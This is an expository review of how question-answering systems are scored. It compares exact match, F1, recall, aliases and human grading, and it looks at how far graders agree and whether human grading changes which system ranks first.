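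On Kamalloo and colleagues' figures, a grader that could recognise any paraphrase of a reference but had no other knowledge would correct only about half to two-thirds of the false rejections. It would accept the 50.3% that mean the same as a reference, and perhaps some of the 15.0% that differ in precision. It would have no reason to accept the Postal Service if the references named other monopolies.

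### Ambiguity in Natural Questions

People often don't notice that a question is ambiguous until they look up the answer. For *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from NQ-open. When a question had several answers, they also wrote a more specific version for each one. One question asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its cinema release on 16 November.

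In the test set, 56% of the questions had more than one answer and 16% had at least four, not counting different wordings of the same answer. In the training set, 47% had more than one, but only one worker looked at each question, so some ambiguity probably went unnoticed.

The researchers classified the ambiguity in 100 examples, some of which had more than one kind:

| What is unclear | Share | Example |
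|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | Two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7 |
| Which property | 27% | A season has 25 episodes, or 26 with a special one |
| Which person or thing | 23% | Two American football players are called Clay Matthews |
| What type of answer | 16% | The singer of a song could be the group or its lead singer |
| What time | 13% | The date of the new season of *Family Guy* depends on the year |
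| Which of several questions | 3% | A question asks for both the British prime minister and the viceroy |

More than half of the questions may be ambiguous even though ambiguity and wrong references together explain only 14% of Kamalloo and colleagues' false rejections. An ambiguous question causes a false rejection only if the system chooses a reading that the annotators did not, and both may often choose the most obvious one. Kamalloo and colleagues also classify questions differently from AmbigQA. For example, they count questions that ask two things as list questions rather than ambiguous ones.

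Min, Michael and colleagues suggest that unmarked ambiguity in the questions makes scores on NQ-open much too low. In a sample of answers they checked, their own system was right on 13 of the 20 questions with a single answer, or 65%. A version of the system scored 42% by exact match on the whole benchmark. This is weak evidence because 20 questions are few and questions with a single answer may be easier.

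### Wrong answers with a high F1

Token F1 gives partial credit for some rewordings, but it also gives credit to wrong answers. Bulian and colleagues cite a SQuAD question about how NP relates to co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The answer "P is not equal to NP" is wrong because it is about a different pair of classes, but five of its six words are in the reference. The reference also has six words, so precision and recall are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83 (Bulian and colleagues print 0.84).

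Here are more of their SQuAD examples:

| Reference | Answer | F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | No |
| Big O notation | O notation | 0.80 | No |
| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| every June | June | 0.67 | No |
| a computer | a very robust and flexible simplification of a computer | 0.25 | Yes |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.00 | Yes |
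| no | He never graduated from the university | 0.00 | Yes |

Word overlap can misstate how correct an answer is, because some words matter much more than others. "Every" is half of "every June", but leaving it out turns a yearly event into a single month. Whether a missing word matters also depends on the question, which F1 ignores. "O notation" and "secondary school" each drop one word out of three and get the same score. The second is a good answer because the question asks which types of teachers are retiring, so "teachers" adds nothing.

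F1 also stays the same when the answer and the reference are swapped, because the swap only exchanges precision and recall. A fuller answer that improves on a short reference therefore scores the same as a short answer that leaves out part of a full reference.

Bulian and colleagues found that a sizeable share of answers at every level of F1 above zero were equivalent to a reference answer, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3. They also used an F1 cut-off of 0.5 to mark answers right or wrong. On answers that did not match a reference exactly, this agreed with human raters 76% of the time, compared with 55% for marking all of them wrong. Choosing the best cut-off from separate training data raised agreement to 83%.

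Benchmarks usually average the F1 scores of individual answers instead of using a cut-off to mark each one right or wrong. An average of 0.6 could come from a system that matches the reference answer exactly on 60% of the questions and shares no words with it on the rest. It could also come from a system that scores 0.6 on every question and may be right on all or none of them.

F1 wrongly rejects long answers far more often than it wrongly accepts them. In Adlakha and colleagues' data, the answers that people accepted had a median F1 of 0.33, so more than half scored below 0.5. Only 3.8% of the 239 answers that people rejected scored 0.5 or higher, and exact match accepted just one of them.

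### Adding references

One remedy is to collect more reference answers. On SQuAD, the extra answers raise Luke's F1 from 87.30 to 94.99, which closes about four-fifths of the gap between its original F1 and its human-graded accuracy. They close about three-quarters of the gap for BiDAF and XLNet.

Human grading raised the scores of search-based systems on Natural Questions by 18 points on average, even though the dataset has five annotators per test question. The annotators all read the same Wikipedia page, so they often mark the same words. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) counted an average of only 1.74 reference answers per test question. An open-domain system may take its answer from a different page with different wording.

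Si and colleagues lengthened the lists automatically by looking up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things, and adding every alias it contained. This would let "Tim Cook" match the reference "Timothy Donald Cook", for instance. For TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, they used aliases that its makers had already collected from Wikipedia.

| Benchmark | References with known aliases | References per question, before and after | Exact match, before and after |
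|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9 → 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9 → 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 32% | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9 → 19.6 |

(The SQuAD scores are low because the system had to find the passages itself.)

TriviaQA scores rose the most because 93% of the dataset's answers are named entities, which tend to have aliases. On Natural Questions, adding aliases made the answer lists more than seven times as long but raised scores by only 1.5 points. In Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment, human grading raised the score of DPR, a similar system, by 12.9 points, so aliases may recover about an eighth of the gap between word matching and human grading. This fits their finding that different forms of a name cause 9.3% of false rejections. Entity databases rarely help when the answer is a number or an ordinary phrase.

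Adding reference answers can only raise a score, even if the new ones are wrong. Si and colleagues therefore checked 50 newly accepted answers from each benchmark and judged 48 correct on Natural Questions, 47 on SQuAD and all 50 on TriviaQA. One debatable case was the answer "Rufus" for a song by "Rufus and Chaka Khan".

Aliases caused more errors when the researchers used them to find extra training passages for SQuAD, where 16 of 50 sampled examples were wrong. For example, the reference answer to a question about Everton football club's nickname is "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, which correctly names the club but does not answer the question.

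### Patterns and word recall

Annotators can also write a reference as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many strings. The pattern `(July 4, )?1960` matches both "1960" and "July 4, 1960". Kamalloo and colleagues tested this approach on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions with patterns as references. They ran seven of their models on it and had people grade the 1,872 distinct answers.

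On CuratedTREC, human-graded accuracy was on average 9.9 points higher than accuracy by pattern matching. That is less than half of the 24-point average gap for exact match on NQ-open, but pattern matching is not the only reason for the difference. CuratedTREC also excludes ambiguous and outdated questions, and the two averages cover different sets of models.

For long answers, a simpler remedy is to use recall instead of F1, so that extra words don't lower the score. If the reference is "London, England" and the answer is "One Direction are from London, England", precision is 2/6, so F1 is only 0.50 even though recall is 1.

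Adlakha and colleagues compared these metrics with human grades on their 1,200 answers, 961 of which people accepted. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which they computed over individual answers with a correction for ties.

| Metric | Mean on accepted answers | Mean on rejected answers | Kendall's tau with human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
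| Recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Switching from F1 to recall matters most for chat models. On the full NQ-open test set, GPT-3.5 scored 1.41 by exact match, 16.22 by F1 and 57.98 by recall. FiD, which was trained to answer in the benchmark's short style, scored 53.93 by F1 and 54.45 by recall.

Exact match and F1 can fall even when more answers are correct. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questions about fictional facts from retrieved passages. When the passages were diverse, adding context raised both recall and the share of answers that a language model graded as correct. Exact match and F1 fell because the answers became longer. Of all 171,228 answers, 32.0% passed the model grader but failed exact match. No people graded these answers, so the result is less direct evidence for recall than Adlakha and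 colleagues' comparison.

Recall ignores any words in the answer that aren't in the reference answer. "It was not Napoleon's army" has a recall of 1 against "Napoleon's", and a system could raise its score by listing several guesses. In Adlakha and colleagues' data, wrong answers had an average recall of 0.23, more than twice their average F1. Recall also gives no credit for synonyms. "P is not equal to NP" still gets 0.83.

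### Formatting errors in 2026 benchmarks

String-matching benchmarks still reject correct answers over small differences in how they are written. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. Models filled in a form, and an answer counted as correct only if every field matched the answer key exactly.

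Some answers failed even when the prompt included the relevant rule. Epstein read many of them and found that models had often given the right answer in different words. For example, they wrote "the entire limb" where the key was "entire_limb", and "only if clinically necessary" where it was "clinically necessary". The SQuAD script would not have matched the first pair, because deleting the underscore turns the key into "entirelimb".

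On nine of the affected questions, models failed 107 times both with and without the rule. Epstein calculated that ignoring differences in capital letters, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have turned only 25 of these failures into passes. Most of the others were paraphrases. Epstein instead reran these questions with a fixed list of options, which reduced the failures from 107 to 16. Every model's overall score rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Some of the improvement may have come from the easier task of choosing from a list, and the data can't separate this from the effect of no longer rejecting paraphrases.

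Rule-based graders can also reject correct answers in mathematics, because the same expression can be typed in several ways. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, audited two such graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 advanced problems with answers in the typesetting language LaTeX. One grader, Math-Verify, rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` because the reference was `\frac{1}{4}`, although both commands produce ¼ and differ only in display size. Both graders rejected "C" because the reference was `\text{(C)}`.

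The choice of grader changed some scores by several points. Qwen3-14B solved 78.0% of the problems according to the standard grader and 84.4% according to Math-Verify, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. For DeepSeek V3.1, the standard grader gave the higher score, 95.2% compared with 89.4% from Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues checked only some answers by hand, so it is unclear how much of each difference comes from false rejections and how much from false acceptances.

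### Faults that string matching does not fix

None of these remedies works for questions with an open-ended set of answers, because no practical list of references or patterns could cover every good one. For example, one question in Adlakha and colleagues' data asks what the Watergate scandal was. The reference describes secret and often illegal activities by members of the Nixon administration, while Flan-T5 described a political scandal that led to Nixon's resignation. People accepted Flan-T5's answer, but its recall is also low because the two descriptions share few words.

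The scoring of ambiguous questions can be only partly fixed. Annotators can record an answer for each reading they find, as the AmbigQA workers did, but aliases, patterns and recall can't add readings the annotators missed, or items missing from the reference answer to a list question.

A wrong reference is even harder to fix, because adding a correct one does not remove it. One AusClinBench question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The answer key, taken from a 2017 review, was 10 years or until age 21. Since 2020, the Australian guideline has been a minimum of 5 years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the old rule and were marked right. Adding the current rule as a second reference would have removed the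 false rejections but kept the 8 false acceptances. Epstein replaced the key and rescored the answers, which moved each model's score up or down by 0.7 points.

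## How far do human graders agree on what is correct?

People who grade short factual answers usually agree with each other. In four studies, two graders gave the same yes-or-no verdict on about 86% to 96% of answers. Graders agree far less on whether a question is ambiguous, or on which of two long answers is better.

### The assessors at TREC-8

*Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) is an early study of grader agreement. It covers the question-answering task at TREC-8, the 1999 round of the Text REtrieval Conference, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs shared tests of search systems. Systems returned short strings of text, and three assessors independently judged the strings for each of the 198 scored questions. The assessors trained for two hours beforehand, and an adjudicator reviewed their disagreements afterwards.

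The assessors disagreed on only 6% of the strings. Agreement looks much weaker among the strings that at least one assessor accepted. The overlap, which is the share of these strings that all three accepted, averaged 0.641.

Both figures are right, because most of the strings were plainly wrong and the overlap leaves out those that all three assessors rejected. If the assessors dispute 60 of 1,000 strings, an overlap of 0.641 means that those 60 are 35.9% of the strings that at least one assessor accepted. At least one assessor then accepted about 167 strings, all three accepted 107, and all three rejected 833. The assessors agree on 94% of all the strings, but on only 64% of those that at least one of them accepted.

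One question asked when French revolutionaries stormed the Bastille. Some assessors accepted "July 14", others accepted "1789", and everyone accepted the full date. They disagreed because the question doesn't specify how much of the date an answer must include. Voorhees and Tice describe such disputes as legitimate differences of opinion and found that comparisons between systems were stable despite them.

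### Agreement in later studies

The table sets TREC-8 beside three later studies of short answers. The last column corrects for chance.

| Study | Graders | Decision | Pairs that agreed | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | Trained assessors | Does the string answer the question? | about 96% | about 0.83 |
| EfficientQA | Raters with web search | Definitely correct or not? | 85.7% | 0.71 |
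| EfficientQA | The same | Definitely correct, possibly correct or incorrect? | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| EfficientQA | The same | Is the question ambiguous? | 61.3% | 0.23 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues | Two of the authors, with web search | Correct or not? | 86.4% | 0.73 |
| Bulian and colleagues | Raters with the passage and a reference | Equivalent or not? | 92% | 0.84 |

The TREC-8 row is an estimate. When three assessors split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. The assessors split on 6% of strings, so pairs disagreed about 4% of the time. In the imagined 1,000 strings, chance would produce about 76% agreement, because nearly all of them are wrong. Kappa is then about 0.83, close to the figure for SQuAD.

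Min and colleagues appear to have computed their kappas for EfficientQA as if graders would pick every label equally often by chance, because all the kappas fit a chance agreement of one half for two labels or one third for three. If one label was more common, the usual formula would give a lower kappa, so even 0.23 may be too high. Because agreement on ambiguity was poor, the organisers treated a question as ambiguous if at least one of its three graders said it was.

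In Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment, the two graders disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers. Most of the disagreements involved ambiguous questions ("what is the corporate tax rate in great britain"), questions with a list of answers ("who dies in the lost city of z") or questions whose answer changes over time ("latest series of keeping up with the kardashians"). Exact match has problems with largely the same kinds of question, apart from its problems with wording. Human grading therefore fully solves the problem of paraphrases but only partly solves the problem of unclear questions.

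Bulian and colleagues evaluated three systems but had several people rate the same comparison only for answers from one of them, XLNet. The raters were unanimous on over 88% of the 2,503 comparisons that received more than one rating. Their agreement was 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows any number of graders and missing ratings. Researchers usually look for at least 0.8. The raters reached that level on answers that had all failed exact match, which had already removed the easiest correct answers.

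### What the graders see and what they may choose

Showing graders a reference answer probably explains much of their high agreement on SQuAD. For example, the British corporate tax rate depends on the year, so a grader with only a search engine has to decide which year the questioner meant, while a grader who sees a reference rate just compares two figures. The passage also helps to clarify what the question means. However, if the reference is wrong, graders may all accept an answer that repeats it.

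Searching the web lets graders catch such faults, but it also introduces errors. One wrong answer in EfficientQA was "Fort Hood", which a Wikipedia page called the most populous US military installation in the world. A grader who found that page could have accepted the answer in good faith. The team of trivia experts that played against the systems also gave this answer.

Agreement also depends on the labels graders can choose from. EfficientQA's pairs of graders disagreed 30.8% of the time when they had three labels, but only 14.3% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct. The 16.5-point difference, which is more than half of all the disagreements, must come from pairs in which one grader chose "possibly correct" and the other "definitely incorrect". Pairs split between "definitely correct" and "definitely incorrect" work out at only about 7% of the total, so most disagreements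 involved the "possibly correct" label.

No study here gave the same short answers to both experts and crowd workers, so the effect of who does the grading is harder to isolate. Kamalloo and colleagues graded the answers themselves and presumably shared an idea of what they were looking for, yet they disagreed with each other about as often as the contest's raters did on "definitely correct". For short factual answers, then, the question seems to limit agreement more than the grader's background does. For long answers, however, expertise affects what graders notice.

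### Strict and lenient standards

A stricter or more lenient standard can change a system's score as much as the switch from exact match to human graders. Counting "possibly correct" answers as correct raises the scores of the eight EfficientQA systems by 11 points on average, slightly more than the 10 points they had already gained from that switch.

On unambiguous questions, the average gain shrinks to 2.4 points, and UnitedQA's shrinks from 12 to 3. Part of that drop comes from how the questions were selected, since no grader had called them ambiguous and a grader who sees only one reading has little reason to choose "possibly correct". Still, graders rarely need that label when they agree on what a question means.

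The rule for settling disagreements between graders also affects how many answers count as correct. Kamalloo and colleagues let a third grader decide. Had they required both of the first two graders to accept an answer, they would have accepted 202 fewer distinct answers than if they had required only one. That difference is 13.6% of all the distinct answers, about the size of the grading gap for DPR, the system in their study that copied phrases from Wikipedia.

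### The rules of quiz competitions

Quiz organisers have had to write their standards down, because players complain about inconsistent rulings. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, borrowed rules from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and from National Academic Quiz Tournaments, a company that runs school and open competitions. Its judges are often parents of the players, so the rules have to be easy to apply. The researchers examined 200 answers on which a trained model grader and people disagreed, looked for quiz rules that explained the human verdicts, and dropped rules that only make sense for speech, such as those on mispronunciation. Seven remained:

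- A widely known alias counts as the name.
- Dates and other numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
- An answer can have less detail than the reference if it keeps the essential information.
- An answer can have more detail if nothing in it contradicts the question or the reference.
- Sharing many words with the reference is not enough if the meaning is different.
- Irrelevant or inaccurate description makes an answer wrong.
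- A correct answer counts even if the reference list omits it.

How specific an answer must be depends on the reference answer. If a question asks where the Eiffel Tower is, "Europe" is wrong when the reference answer is "France" but right when it is "Europe".

Li and colleagues' rule on numbers would settle the Bastille dispute. It rejects "2021" when the reference answer for the start of Joe Biden's presidency is "Jan 20, 2021", so it would also reject both "July 14" and "1789" if the reference were a full date. This is stricter than EfficientQA, where graders could accept a year in place of a month and year.

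The rules are less helpful for "who has the most superbowl rings", another EfficientQA question, which could be about any person, including coaches, or only players, or teams. All three graders noticed the ambiguity. They gave "Pittsburgh Steelers", the correct team, three different labels. For "Tom Brady", the correct player, two chose "definitely correct" and none chose "incorrect", although two coaches have more rings. The graders evidently thought the questioner meant a player, but none of the seven rules covers that judgment. Either of two rules would be workable, but graders need to know whether to accept every reasonable reading, which would admit both answers, or only the most natural one, which would probably admit only Brady.

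Quiz writers mostly avoid this problem by asking clearer questions. When the EfficientQA organisers ran a match between systems and trivia experts, they left out overly ambiguous questions and any whose answer depended on the date. A single judge then researched every answer and judged it by a standard the organisers called "actually correct". The judge could accept "to pass away" as the meaning of crossing the rainbow bridge, although the only reference answer was "heaven". A surname was enough unless it could cause confusion, as "Roosevelt" might.

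Some responses are hard to judge even with written rules. Li and colleagues collected 504 difficult responses from *Jeopardy!*, including some on which the show reversed its ruling. One clue described a fibre-optic instrument for looking inside a surgical patient. The expected response was "laparoscope", and the show first rejected "endoscope" but later accepted it.

Li and colleagues also gave their rules to crowd workers, who graded answers from several question-answering datasets. On the 6,626 answers with two grades, agreement (alpha) was 0.75, lower than Bulian and colleagues' 0.84, but the answers came from more varied sources, including biomedical texts and stories. The comparison can't show whether the rules helped, because nobody graded the same answers without them.

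### Paragraph-length answers

Agreement tends to fall when graders judge more than a final answer. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had several people grade language models' solutions to 50 statistics problems. The graders agreed more on whether the final answer was correct than on the quality of the explanation or reasoning.

A response to a "how" or "why" question may contain no single final answer to check. For years, researchers scored such responses with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the response and the reference, allowing gaps. It then combines precision and recall as token F1 does. For the response "Napoleon's army liberated Warsaw in 1806" and the reference "Warsaw was liberated by Napoleon's army in 1806", the longest shared sequence is "Napoleon's army in 1806". Those four words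 give a precision of 4/6, a recall of 4/8 and a score of 0.57. Token F1, which ignores word order, would be 0.86.

ROUGE-L works badly on long answers. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested it on ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The paper compared real systems with two methods that were not designed to answer the question.

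| Answer | ROUGE-L on the validation questions |
|---|---|
| An answer to a randomly chosen training question | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier system that searches Wikipedia | 16.1 |
| BART + DPR, another such system | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |
| The longest human-written reference | 21.2 |

Copying the question beat both earlier systems, and the new system beat the human answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of answers, however, the raters preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14% of the time, with the rest ties. (The human answers had some disadvantage under ROUGE-L, because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may try not to repeat them.)

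The raters found the work hard too. Most were computer science graduate students, and the questions covered subjects such as history and biology. They could consult Wikipedia but said specialists would judge the facts better. They also struggled with answers that were partly right and then contradicted or repeated themselves.

### What experts disagree about

Experts in the same field don't always agree on which answer is better. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose the better of two answers and explain why. The answers came from Reddit users and GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. In the four fields with more than one expert, agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for history, 0.52 for biology, 0.50 for physics and 0.40 for economics. These values are uncertain because each field had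 only 20 questions, but all are below the values for yes-or-no verdicts on correctness in the short-answer studies.

The researchers compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that crowd workers had written for an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowd workers. Crowd workers were more likely to choose based on conciseness or specific detail, which people can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups looked at different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

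In one comparison from Xu and colleagues' study, an expert judged two answers about why people go bald on top of the head first. The expert preferred the answer that gave hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave only a hormonal theory, and added that both had missed genetics. Another reader could reasonably prefer one well-explained cause to two explained in less detail. Xu and colleagues argue that such disagreement doesn't mean one of the experts has failed. They recommend judging accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding separately instead of giving one overall verdict. None of the 12 automatic metrics they tested reliably matched the experts' overall preferences.

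Experts also disagree about the work of newer systems, which write whole reports with citations. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked reports on computer science questions in sets of three, with two experts ranking each set and ties allowed. When their rankings were converted into pairwise comparisons, the two experts agreed 55.0% of the time. If "first is better", "second is better" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and kappa would be about 0.33.

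Some of these disagreements were mild, with one expert declaring a tie and the other naming a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that half credit for such cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but that can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The figure would make sense if they gave full credit, which would mean the experts chose opposite winners for about 17% of pairs.

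Published agreement is higher for some other benchmarks of long reports, such as OpenScholar (68%) and ResearchQA (84%). The choice of systems explains some of the difference. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems, several of them close in quality. When they kept only a strong, a middling and a weak one, agreement rose substantially. High agreement may therefore come from easy comparisons rather than good graders.

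The experts also had different priorities. They ranked the reports and also rated their separate qualities. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended heavily on whether citations supported the claims. More training on common definitions wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because the experts would still weigh the qualities differently.

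### Grading with lists of required facts

Long answers are easier to grade if the grader splits the task into smaller decisions. NIST's assessors began doing this in 2003, and *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the same approach in a 2024 test of systems that search and then write an answer. An assessor first lists the facts, or nuggets, that a good answer should contain, and marks each one "vital" if a good answer must include it or "okay" if it is welcome but not required. The assessor then reads each system's answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the fraction of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

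For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, Pradeep and colleagues print five nuggets from each of two lists, with verdicts on the same answer. In the excerpt from a list that assessors had edited, the only vital nugget is that the rulers sold slaves to European traders. The answer contains it, so it would score 1 out of 1 on this excerpt. The other excerpt, which a language model wrote and graded, has four vital nuggets, including wars to capture slaves and the exchange of slaves for firearms, and the answer gets 2 out of 4. The full lists are longer, but the example shows that the disagreement has shifted to which nuggets are vital, since two people might easily agree that an answer doesn't mention firearms and still disagree about whether it has to.

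The 2024 test can't show how large that effect is among human assessors, because no second assessor wrote a separate list for a question or repeated the grading. The same assessor worked on a question's list and graded the answers to it, which kept the interpretation of each nugget consistent.

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, does include repeated grading by physicians, who decide whether a model's reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Nearly all combinations had two graders, so raw agreement was about 77.5%. But the physicians said yes 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement.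 Kappa is therefore only about 0.36, not much higher than for experts ranking whole reports.

Missing information accounts for some of this. In a separate process, physicians had agreed on labels for part of the data, according to the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with a disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
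| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed twice as often when the patient had left something out, but no more often when medicine had no settled answer. This resembles the results for short questions, where unclear wording causes more disputes than difficult facts. Labels for these two conditions explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explains much more. The great majority of the variation depends on the particular case, in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

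### Is there a true score to compare a metric with?

Graders disagree too little about short answers to support the objection that there is no true score and that the grading gap only measures the distance between a metric and somebody's opinion. If 13.6% of each model's answers in Kamalloo and colleagues' study were in dispute and all of those were wrong, the gap for InstructGPT without examples would fall from 59 points to about 45. DPR's 13-point gap could disappear, so disagreement could explain a small gap, but only if all the disputes were resolved in the same direction. In EfficientQA, even the strict human score was above exact match for all eight systems.

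A benchmark score is an average, so random disagreements between graders largely cancel out, but differences in leniency don't if one person does all the grading. In HealthBench, the identity of the physician explains 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often physicians say yes. A score from a single physician could easily be 7 points above or below the group's average. If ten physicians shared the work equally, the typical error from differences in leniency would be about 2 points.

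Averaging graders' judgments doesn't settle whether "1789" is a good enough date, or whether a question about Super Bowl rings is about players. A system has a different true score under each grading standard. UnitedQA's scores of 65.8% and 78.1% are both accurate, and a metric can be tested against either. It would be misleading to grade one system strictly and another leniently, or to report a gap between human and automatic scores without giving the standard.

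The objection is strongest for overall preferences between long answers, where experts may agree on every fact and still choose differently. Naming a single "correct" winner hides this disagreement and makes a metric that matches the minority's choice look wrong. Reporting the share of experts who preferred each answer would avoid this.

HealthBench doesn't measure how often graders disagree with themselves, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reviewed the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If much of the disagreement about long answers is inconsistency of this kind, more grades per answer will bring the average closer to a stable score, but if it comes from different priorities, they will only give a more precise measure of how opinion is divided.

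## Does human grading change which system wins?

Human grading can change which system wins, but mostly when the systems write different kinds of answers or had nearly equal automatic scores. Systems that answer in the same style tend to gain similar amounts, so their order changes little.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose that people accept every answer that matches a reference, so that p = 1 in the identity from the first section. Human-graded accuracy is then m + q·(1 − m), where m is the share of answers that match and q is the share of the others that people accept. If system A leads system B on exact match, B overtakes A under human grading when

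q_B·(1 − m_B) − q_A·(1 − m_A) > m_A − m_B

The left side is the difference between the two grading gaps, and the right side is how far B trails A on exact match. For example, if half of A's answers match and people accept 30% of the rest, A scores 65%. If 40% of B's answers match, B needs more than 25 points from the other 60% to win, so people have to accept more than about 42% of those.

B can't overtake A if q is the same for both, because human-graded accuracy can also be written as q + (1 − q)·m, which always rises with m. Human grading then multiplies A's lead by 1 − q, so with a q of 0.30, a 10-point lead shrinks to 7 points.

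The trailing system can therefore overtake the leader only if it has a higher q. Systems of similar accuracy that learned the same terse style usually have similar q values. A system that writes full sentences can have a much higher q, because many of its mismatches are correct. When two systems are almost tied on exact match, a slightly higher q for the trailing system is enough to reverse their order.

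Faulty references make a reversal a little more likely. If people reject the same share of each system's matching answers, A loses more points because more of its answers match.

### Rankings that hold

System rankings based on human grading are stable when the graders change. For TREC-8, Voorhees and Tice ranked 41 runs (sets of answers submitted by the contestants) using different assessors' judgments. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was about 0.96, which means two rankings typically put only about 2% of the pairs of runs in a different order.

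However, these judgments are hard to reuse for later systems. Voorhees and Tice note that answers, unlike documents, have no identifiers. A judgment of a document still applies when a new search engine returns that document, but a new question-answering system may word its answer in a way that no assessor has seen.

In the EfficientQA contest, exact match and strict human grading put 26 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.86. The ranking of the eight systems is the same under strict and looser human grading. One pair changes order when only unambiguous questions are counted, although Min and colleagues write that the ranking is unchanged. FB system trails MS UnitedQA by 0.6 points on the full set and leads it by 0.9 on the unambiguous questions.

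### Reversals on Natural Questions

The table applies the condition to four pairs of systems, two from EfficientQA and two from Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment. All figures are in percentage points.

| Winner under human grading | Winner on exact match | Exact-match deficit | Extra gain from human grading | Human-graded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB Hybrid | MS UnitedQA | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
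| NAVER RDR | UCLNLP-FB | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| InstructGPT (few-shot) | EMDR² | 19.3 | 22.0 | 2.7 |
| InstructGPT (few-shot) | DPR | 12.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |

In EfficientQA, both reversals changed the winner of a track. FB Hybrid overtook MS UnitedQA in the unlimited track, where they had almost tied on exact match. In the 500 MiB track, NAVER RDR, which copies phrases from passages, overtook UCLNLP-FB, which returns the stored answer to the most similar question.

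UCLNLP-FB gained little from human grading because most of its errors were answers to a different question. Min and colleagues confirmed this in an error analysis of 100 development questions, 50 of which the system got wrong. In 47 of those 50 cases, it had retrieved the wrong stored question, and 25 of the retrieved questions were on a different topic. For example, a question about the lyric "don't it make you feel like dancing" retrieved one about "you make me feel like dancing".

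InstructGPT caused much larger changes in the rankings in Kamalloo and colleagues' experiment. With examples in its prompt, it ranked eleventh of twelve systems on exact match and first under human grading. Without examples, it rose from last to joint fourth. The automatic rankings correlated only weakly with the human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1.

Most of that disagreement comes from InstructGPT. Exact match and human grading put 24 pairs of models in opposite orders, and 17 of those pairs include one of the two InstructGPT settings. Among the ten search-based models alone, tau is about 0.66 for exact match and 0.84 for token F1. So F1 ranked open-domain systems fairly well before chat-style models arrived, even though its scores were too low.

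Some of the remaining disagreement is probably sampling noise. On the 301 sampled questions, Contriever scores below both FiD and ANCE+ on exact match but above both in human grading. On all 3,610 test questions, it also scores above both on exact match. The exact-match rankings of the ten models on the sample and on the full test set agree with a tau of only about 0.80, and the top model changes from EMDR² on the sample to R2-D2 on the full set.

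### Is the new winner really better?

Few-shot InstructGPT beat EMDR² by 75.8% to 73.1%, or 228 correct answers to 220. With 301 questions, the standard error of a score near 75% is about 2.5 points, so a lead of eight answers could easily be due to chance.

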